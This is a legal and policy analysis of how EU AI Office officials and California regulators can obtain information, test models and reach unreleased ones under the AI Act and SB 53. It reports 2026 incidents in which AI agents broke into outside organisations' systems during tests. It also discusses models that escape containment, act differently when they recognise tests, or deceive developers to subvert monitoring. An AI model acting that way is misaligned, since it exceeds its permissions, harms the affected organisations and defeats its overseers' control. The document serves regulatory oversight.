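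The office may use many of its powers over systems before it opens a formal investigation. If national law requires a court to authorise entry, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the office suspects an infringement. The judge cannot review whether the investigation is necessary or demand information from the office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the office's decision is lawful.

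The law gives officials some room to learn about a model by inspecting the chatbot built on it, because the office may use what it collects for any purpose under the AI Act, which includes the rules on models. However, officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and may examine only material relevant to their tasks, which under Article 75 concern systems. If they inspected the company to check whether a chatbot tells users that it is an AI, the company could argue in court that they had no right to copy the model's safety tests. They would have a better case for copying the tests if they suspected that the chatbot manipulated people, since the cause might well be in the model.

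For now, the office would also have few rules to enforce through such an inspection, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027. Until then, it would mostly check compliance with the transparency rules and the bans on harmful practices.

### Learning what to ask for

A written request is useful only if officials know what to ask for, and they often have to learn this from others. The AI Office has therefore opened three channels for outsiders and insiders to report problems.

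Any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool. As CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains, the tool is based on Article 85 and covers only AI systems that the office supervises exclusively. A user can therefore use it to complain about a developer's chatbot, but not about how the developer evaluated the model.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article 89(2) that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They are well placed to notice some problems because they use the model every day and can compare its behaviour with the technical information the provider must give them. For example, a company might report that after an update in June, the model began carrying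 out a type of request that its documentation says it refuses. The office could then ask the provider for its test results from before and after the update. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the complainant's views before closing them.

People who work with a provider can use the Whistleblower Tool to report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page by Latvia's central bank. The tool covers general-purpose models as well as the systems the AI Office supervises. It is the channel most likely to reveal that a company skipped a test or overruled its own safety staff, since customers rarely see either.

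Officials have to be careful how they use such a report. If an employee tells them that the company discarded a bad test result on 14 March, requesting that day's records would help the company work out who talked. Requesting every run of the same test between January and June would produce the same record and reveal less about the source. The broader request is also easier to defend as a normal check on the company's evaluations, although it gives the office more to read.

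Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, national authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work. If they suspect a problem with a system covered by Article 75, the AI Office must tell them within four months whether it intends to act, and give reasons if it does not.

### Confidentiality

The implementing regulation sets out how the Commission must protect business secrets in proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to identify each passage it considers secret, give reasons document by document and supply a version without the secrets. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

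The Commission may also reject a claim of secrecy, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must then tell the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can disclose the information only after adopting a reasoned decision, notifying the company and waiting at least another week.

Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file, including any documents from informants. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may then read the documents unredacted, under terms that forbid them to share the contents with the provider's staff. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the provider's defence.

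Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily is deemed to accept that the provider may see them in this way. The European Commission has promised to treat reports made through its tools confidentially, but the implementing regulation does not expressly exempt them from access to the file. A small software company that complains about its model supplier should therefore expect the supplier's lawyers to read the complaint if the case reaches the stage where the supplier gets access to the file.

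## Testing the model itself under EU law

A company's reply to a request for information is still its own account. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can check that account by evaluating the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

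### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested information under Article 91 and what it gathered is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first requesting information.

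The difference matters when officials need to act quickly. If they learned that a systemic-risk model was helping people break into hospital networks, they could go straight to testing. If the model was below the compute threshold and the Commission had not designated it, they would have to send questions, wait for the reply and then explain why it fell short. The Act does not define "insufficient". An incomplete answer would presumably qualify, and so might a complete one that officials cannot verify on paper, such as a claim that the model always refuses a certain kind of request.

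Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, so documents that a company volunteers do not seem to count. The formal requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October therefore brought the office closer to being able to test their models for compliance. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. Vague answers would give the office its first ground for testing the models.

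On either ground, the office must first consult the European AI Board, though it does not need the Board's approval. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, so waiting for the next meeting could take more than three months. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, and a written one would be much faster.

### The scientific panel's qualified alert

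The Act specifically mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a trigger for a systemic-risk evaluation, though the office can start one without an alert. The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Under Article 90, the alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons (ai-act-law.eu).

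Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. The panel has 60 members, so 31 must agree. The panel's rules of procedure may make reaching 31 easier, because they have to cover voting by silence procedure, in which members who do not object normally count as agreeing. The panel needs the support of only a third of its members, or 20 people, to ask the Commission to send a request for information.

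The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it. If the office decides to act, it must first inform the Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. The office may also close the alert without acting.

The panel has existed since 1 June 2026. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models and whether people can still monitor the newest models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November, lists no alert, but this is weak evidence that there has been none because the Commission can withhold the panel's confidential work.

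### What an access decision can require

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the forms of access, came into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The March draft, summarised in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), already listed weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, so the most intrusive forms of access remained after the public consultation.

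To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that must state its reasons, the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions, the deadline and the fine for failing to provide access. The regulation sets no standard deadline, but the provider must act without undue delay. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so officials checking how a model answers medical questions would struggle to justify demanding its weights.

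The regulation lists several forms of access. The right-hand column gives examples of what testers could learn from each.

| Form of access | What testers could learn |
|---|---|
| API | How the model answers, and how often it refuses |
| The access that employees have | How versions with fewer safeguards behave |
| Source code | How the filters and monitoring around the model work |
| Weights | What the model can do once someone has trained it to stop refusing |
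| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Whether a change inside the model or its memory alters its behaviour |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the provider protects the model in the way its documents describe |

The list is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for a form of access that the provider does not give its own staff.

Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This could matter as much as the form of access. If officials ran 500 hacking tasks ten times each, and every attempt used two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the test would need ten billion tokens. That would take a week at a million tokens a minute and almost ten weeks at 100,000 tokens a minute. The Commission can avoid such delays by setting a minimum speed and capacity in its decision.

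The Commission can have logging switched off only as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A developer that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass them, or work out which tip-off the officials were following. However, developers also use logs to detect misuse and intrusions, so a company may have a fair security reason to keep some of them.

### What the weights add

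When testers use an API, they reach the model through the provider's filters and settings. If they send 1,000 differently worded requests for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses them all, they learn that the safeguards held against those requests, but not whether the model could help without the safeguards.

With the weights, the testers could train the model a little further on examples of it complying until it stopped refusing, then ask the same questions again. If biologists found the new answers accurate, the dangerous knowledge would already have been in the model, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it the same way. If the answers were wrong or useless, that would support a provider's claim that the model adds little risk, but it would not prove it, because better training might have brought out more.

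Officials do not always need the weights to test a model. A provider could offer a version without refusals through an API, or let the testers retrain the model on the provider's servers, but the testers would then rely on the provider to supply the right version. Having the weights also lets testers examine the calculations inside the model as it runs, which may help them find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

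Handling the weights is hard in practice. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, more than the memory of a dozen H100 chips. The Commission would need suitable hardware and would have to guard its copy as carefully as the developer guards the original. Access to the hosting infrastructure avoids both problems because the weights can stay where they are, but officials would have to trust that the provider had turned off its logs.

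### Independent experts

The Commission can recruit outside evaluators through an open call for expressions of interest. It may keep the successful applicants on a standing list and appoint people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and any earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. For example, if a testing firm worked for Google in May 2026 and the Commission wanted it to evaluate an OpenAI model in February 2027, the Commission would have to consider the Google contract but could still appoint the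 firm.

This flexibility is useful because few organisations know how to test frontier models, and many of those learned by working for the developers. A strict ban on such ties would leave the Commission with independent experts who lacked experience. But the flexibility also lets a provider dispute almost any appointment.

The provider may object to an expert by sending "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment because of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. It may also end the appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation does not require the Commission to pause the evaluation while it considers an objection.

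When enforcement began, the European Commission announced that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as Lead Scientific Adviser, partly to support model testing. Abate is also listed as a member of the panel and so can vote on alerts to the office.

### How the EU obtained Mythos

The Commission could not compel access to any model before 2 August 2026. Its attempts to get Anthropic's Mythos for the EU best show what it could obtain by asking. Anthropic announced in April that the model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

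In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Officials also planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model in person, and Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) dates the first meetings to 28 May.

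That weekend Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, but several later articles treat the offer as the moment when the EU got Mythos. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published on 17 June by the Brussels think tank CEPS, already lists ENISA among the recipients, although the Commission confirmed access only on 10 September. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by the time of that announcement, which is reported in The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

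The EU therefore waited about five months from Anthropic's first announcement and more than three from the offer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The EU's success in asking for access depended heavily on the company, though two companies are too few to show a pattern. Anthropic was also restricting Mythos for everyone, not only for Europeans, and during the talks the US government ordered the model offline.

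It is also unclear how much the August powers helped. They had been in force for 39 days when the Commission announced the access, and the Commission has not said whether they changed Anthropic's mind.

ENISA's access is also narrower than what the Commission could demand under Article 92. The agency works on cybersecurity, and its tests would not normally cover biological weapons or a model's tendency to deceive. Techzine reports that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were active in the version ENISA is testing. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings may well reach the office, but the public announcement mentions access only for ENISA.

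The relevant power is in Article 92 of the AI Act, and the Commission has not said that it used that power here. The Next Web, which presents the arrangement as an early example of the Act at work, attributes the power to Article 55 instead.

### No public decision so far

As of early December 2026, no Article 92 decision is public. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, describes the requests for information as the office's first formal step and mentions no evaluation. The November open letter asks EU leaders to make sure that evaluations follow the requests, which suggests its signatories knew of no evaluation. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish a decision, so it could have made one privately.

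The Commission has at least threatened to use the power. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. A company that takes the threat seriously may prefer to offer access on terms it can negotiate. The Commission then gets results sooner, but it cannot fine the company for withdrawing that access later.

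### What could slow an evaluation

A provider could challenge an access decision in court. Under the EU treaties it has two months to ask for annulment, and the decision continues to apply during the case unless the judges suspend it. The provider could argue that the office failed to consult the Board properly, that the information it already had was sufficient, or that the access went beyond what the evaluation required. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts developers' own testing beyond the office's reach.

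If the judges did suspend the decision, the provider would gain time but not escape a fine, because the limitation period stops while the case is before the Court. The larger loss would be evidence, because developers replace their best models every few months and a test that began after two years of litigation would examine a model that few people still used.

The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. It must make a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act and show urgency because of a risk of serious damage. Officials who have not been able to test a model may find urgency hard to show, although an incident such as the Hugging Face breach could provide the evidence.

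Trade secrets are a weak reason for delay, because Article 92 contains no exception for them. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must check that they have security protocols or access to them, and the experts must commit to confidentiality. Security is a better argument for the provider, since each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The provider could reasonably offer access on its own premises or servers, and the two sides might then spend weeks agreeing on the terms, as Anthropic and ENISA did.

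Security clearance could be a problem for tests that involve classified information. Panel members must follow the EU's rules on classified material, but an EU clearance does not entitle anyone to see American nuclear secrets. If a developer ran its nuclear-weapons tests with a US agency, the Commission's experts might get the model but not the questions or expected answers, and would have to write their own. The implementing regulation does not specify what clearance, if any, an evaluator needs. Up to a fifth of the panel may come from outside the EU and its close partners such as Norway, and the 60 members include nationals of the United States and China. That could make some governments reluctant to share material with the panel.

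The US government can interfere more directly. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes how access to Mythos 5 and its more widely available sibling, Fable 5, stopped on 12 June 2026 on national security grounds. CEPS reports that the US government had ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). If the Commission's powers had been in force that month, it could have ordered Anthropic to provide a model that the US government had told it to switch off.

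The Commission also faces pressure over trade. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An evaluation is less provocative than a fine, and the Commission can carry one out without announcing it. But demanding the weights of a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction, since a US company would have to show a foreign government its most valuable asset.

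## Whether EU powers reach models that have not been released

The AI Act is a product law, like EU rules on toys or machinery, and mainly applies once a company places something on the market. For a general-purpose model, that means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. A frontier developer may train a model for months, test whether it can break into computer systems and let its own engineers use it before any customer sees it. The European Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks that providers must address, and both can arise before release.

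Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can demand any information about a model before its release. The question became urgent in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached outside organisations' systems during security tests.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" applies only to AI systems and means that the company supplies the system to a user, or uses it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

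If a model leaves its test environment and reaches a real company's servers, its developer can argue that this exception does not apply and that the exemption still protects it. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A developer whose model escapes was not trying to do that.

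Article 3(63) excludes pre-market research models themselves from the definition of a general-purpose model, while Article 2(8) concerns what the company does with them. Every systemic-risk model is by definition a general-purpose model, so a model outside that definition carries no systemic-risk duties, however much compute went into it. The AI Office therefore has no compliance to check with its powers under Articles 91 and 92.

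### Provisions that apply before release

Other parts of the Act make little sense if it applies only after a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The notice required by Article 52 can be due before training ends. Those who read the Act narrowly can answer that both provisions concern models the company later sells, and that the early notice only gives officials time to prepare.

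Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model in purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The recital also repeats the exclusion for research models, adding the condition that research, development and prototyping must be the model's sole purpose. Under that wording, a company that tests a model in the lab and also has it write code for a commercial product could not rely on the exclusion. This argument is weakened by the fact that recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

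In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Any further development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. Soares reports that the Commission told Tech Policy Press in September 2026 that the duty to mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The guidelines show how the Commission will apply the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice.

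Signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made commitments that apply before release. They will run lighter evaluations at set points during development, and protect the model against theft and track serious incidents throughout its lifecycle. The Code cannot extend the Act, however, so if the narrow reading is correct, a company could break these commitments before release without breaking the law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies are keeping their commitments. That would give officials a specific question to ask, even where the underlying duty is uncertain.

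### Successors and models never meant for sale

An unreleased model may be the next version of a product, or the company may never intend to sell it. The two cases raise different legal problems.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model in January, sells it from June, and in September tests a stronger version made by training the same model further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the September version is still the same model, which has been on the market since June, so the exemption for unreleased models no longer covers it. If the September version came from a new pre-training run, it is a new model and the dispute about Article 2(8) applies in full. Officials cannot tell these cases apart from the outside, and the company chooses the product names, so they need to ask which pre-training run a model came from.

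If the company does release the new model, even the narrow reading only delays the AI Office's access to information. Officials could learn from the technical documentation and follow-up requests in November about a failed test in July, but that would be too late to influence how the company handled it.

A model that the company never sells is harder to reach. The Act's definition of a provider refers to someone who places a model on the market, so a company could argue that it is not the provider of a model it keeps to itself. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by treating internal use as placing on the market when the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that generates the training data for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but one that only helps researchers run experiments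 probably would not. Companies therefore cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act, as Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

The Commission's case for reaching an unreleased model is strongest when the model is a new version that shares a pre-training run with a product already on sale, and weakest when the model is used purely for research. For a research model, the Commission would have to rely on the word "always" in a recital against the text of two articles.

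### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in a test of the same kind.

Accounts differ on how the EU heard about the first two incidents. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He called on the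 AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Both men could be right. If a company called the Commission the evening before publishing a blog post, the Commission would have heard first, and a member of the Parliament would still have learned the news from the post. The amount of notice matters more than the order of events, but the official did not say how much the companies gave. No comparable official statement has surfaced about Google's incident.

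Both disclosures also came just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so it could only ask for more information. The official said the companies were still supplying it and more formal steps might follow. When the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Officials first need to know whether a model was already on the market, because Article 2(8) protects only tests that take place before release. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model. The Commission's claim to authority over the best-known incident is therefore close to its weakest, unless the model shares a pre-training run with one that OpenAI sells. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say in September which model versions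 were available in the EU, so outsiders cannot check whether any given company's model was on the market.

### The October requests

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

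*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Constantin adds that the office wanted to know how the two companies contain and test their models. Five days before the Euronews report, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the office's first requests to providers also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These questions largely concern what happens before release.

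The question about EU organisations fits a theory that an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews. In remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny, the official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

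The comparison explains why regulators would want to act, but not which article lets them. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes impact on the EU market, but its scope depends on someone placing a model on the market, and OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes a test.

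Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less definite, telling Soares that experts have not settled how far the office can use its powers before a release. He compared the problem with EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue in its defense that it never meant the product to leave its control. With AI, he said, regulators may have to look at what the company did to keep the product under its control. That inquiry would depend on test plans and records of containment measures, which the office could not obtain under the narrow reading.

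The official's remark is also in some tension with the Commission's statement that duties start with pre-training. The two are compatible if the official was describing a policy of acting on those duties only after something has gone wrong, which the office could change whenever it liked. If the official meant that the law itself imposes this limit, the office would need a court ruling or new legislation to act earlier.

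As of early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument has a firmer basis in the Act than the laboratory comparison, because Article 55 mentions risks from development. But it holds only if the duty to assess risk applies while the research is under way.

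### What officials can demand under each reading

Suppose a developer starts pre-training a model on 1 February 2027. On 10 July the model escapes during a test and disrupts a company in the EU, and on 1 September the developer releases it. The date from which officials can demand information about the model depends on which reading of the law is correct.

| Reading | Demands possible from | If the developer never released the model |
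|---|---|---|
| The Act exempts all development and testing | 1 September | Never |
| The Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market | 10 July | From 10 July |
| Duties run from the start of pre-training | 1 February | Uncertain, and partly dependent on how the company uses the model |

Even under the narrow reading, the office could learn something about unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on sale, so officials can ask how they protect those models. If a company tests released and unreleased models in the same environment, its answers about the released ones may also reveal a good deal about the others. The development plans in signatories' Model Reports can also alert officials to a stronger version of the same model. But the office could not require the company to provide test transcripts from the new model or access to it.

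Under the escape theory, the office could investigate an escape in detail, including the company's decisions beforehand. It would have no right to ask about a model that tried to escape and failed, though such near misses are the best warning of a later escape. It would also depend on someone reporting the escape, and the scientific panel's experts have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

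The lifecycle reading would let officials ask about evaluation results and security measures during training, and request access to the model before anyone outside the company used it. This reading is the closest to California's law, which requires filings about internal use. But with a few dozen evaluators, the office could follow only a small number of training runs.

Even then, the Commission's strongest sanctions, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, would have little effect on one that is not on the market. An order to reduce a risk would fit better, but could come only after an evaluation. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify what they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. He also warns that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Unless officials can ask about both,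 they would have to take the company's word that the new model does not have the same problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that they cannot be fined for breaches they disclosed in July, even if the Act covered the tests. The power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. This argument would not protect them if they gave misleading answers to the October requests.

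The EU could settle the matter by amending the Act, but the Commission has little reason to propose this while it maintains that its existing powers are sufficient. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's view that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and mitigate risks under threat of fines or bans. Politicians are also reconsidering who should pay for damage, and in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Benifei discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. New liability rules could help the victims of an escaped model, but they would not by themselves give the AI Office a right to see the test it escaped from. Whether the AI Office already has that right may remain unclear until a company challenges a fine or an order to provide access before the Court of Justice.

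## Reading confidential summaries and incident reports in California and New York

Californian officials can learn about a model before its release, whereas lawyers disagree about whether EU officials can. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to report to the state on risks from models they use only internally. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state receives far less information than the AI Office could demand if the Commission's view of the AI Act prevails.

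### Whom the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The computing power a developer intends to use counts toward the threshold, so a company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations comes under the law on the day the run begins. A start-up that lightly retrains someone else's large model probably does not, because only the computing power the start-up itself uses counts.

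A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if its affiliates bring in enough revenue. An independent company whose revenue jumps from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 does not become large until January 2028. Until then it need not publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries, however capable its models are.

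### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of assessments of internal use | Large developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
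| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights and its handling of risks from internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, and sets no particular standard for the topics.

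A smaller developer's transparency report only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send a model to a government testing institute without publishing anything.

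Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not specify who may ask to see it. Cal OES has no right to see it, which leaves the Attorney General, who would need a subpoena under some other law.

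### The confidential summary

Section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The developer decides most of what this requires in practice.

The company first decides what to assess. The law does not separately require it to assess internal use every quarter, and "any assessment" could mean that a company with no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company's framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. If the company commits in its framework to an assessment at that point, skipping it violates the framework and can lead to a penalty. If the company commits only to "consider" the risk,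 officials have much less to enforce.

An assessment counts only if it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A study of whether agents could sabotage the company's safety research would probably qualify, but a company might classify a study of agents that exceed their permissions as ordinary security work and leave it out.

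The law does not specify how long the summary must be or list what it must contain. If a company wrote a 60-page assessment that rated the risk as low, and two of its reviewers disagreed in writing, it could send Cal OES one page that gave the rating and omitted the disagreement. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but allows reasonable statements made in good faith. The company's lawyers would say that any summary leaves things out.

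Timing matters just as much to an official who wants a warning. If a company files on 1 April and its engineers start using a much stronger model on 5 April, the next summary is not due until 1 July, 87 days later, and the company could have released the model by then. The company may also choose a longer interval, provided that the schedule is reasonable and it informs Cal OES in writing. The schedule does not need Cal OES's approval. Cal OES could object to a yearly schedule as too infrequent, but only a court could decide whether the schedule was reasonable, and only the Attorney General could sue for a penalty.

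Cal OES cannot demand the assessment behind a summary. An official can still ask the company for it, but the company can refuse. If the company answers, the ban on misleading statements applies, so even an informal question has some value. The law also does not require developers to keep the underlying assessments, because the five-year rule covers only what they redact from published documents.

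The law also sets few rules for what Cal OES does with the summaries. The agency must review incident reports but has no such duty for the summaries. It must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with other parts of government does not mention the summaries, and the annual public reports that start in 2027 will not cover them. If nobody at Cal OES understands a summary, it could therefore never reach anyone who would. This is a real possibility because the agency mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

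An official who reads the summaries can learn more by comparing them with public documents. If a company announces that its engineers have used a new model since March, and it has committed in its framework to an assessment before extensive internal use, the next summary should mention that model. Once the company releases the model, it must summarise the assessments again in its transparency report. If the company rated the risk of cyberattack as low in its June summary and high in its September report, the official can ask what changed and whether the company knew of the higher risk in June.

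### Which incidents California counts

A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

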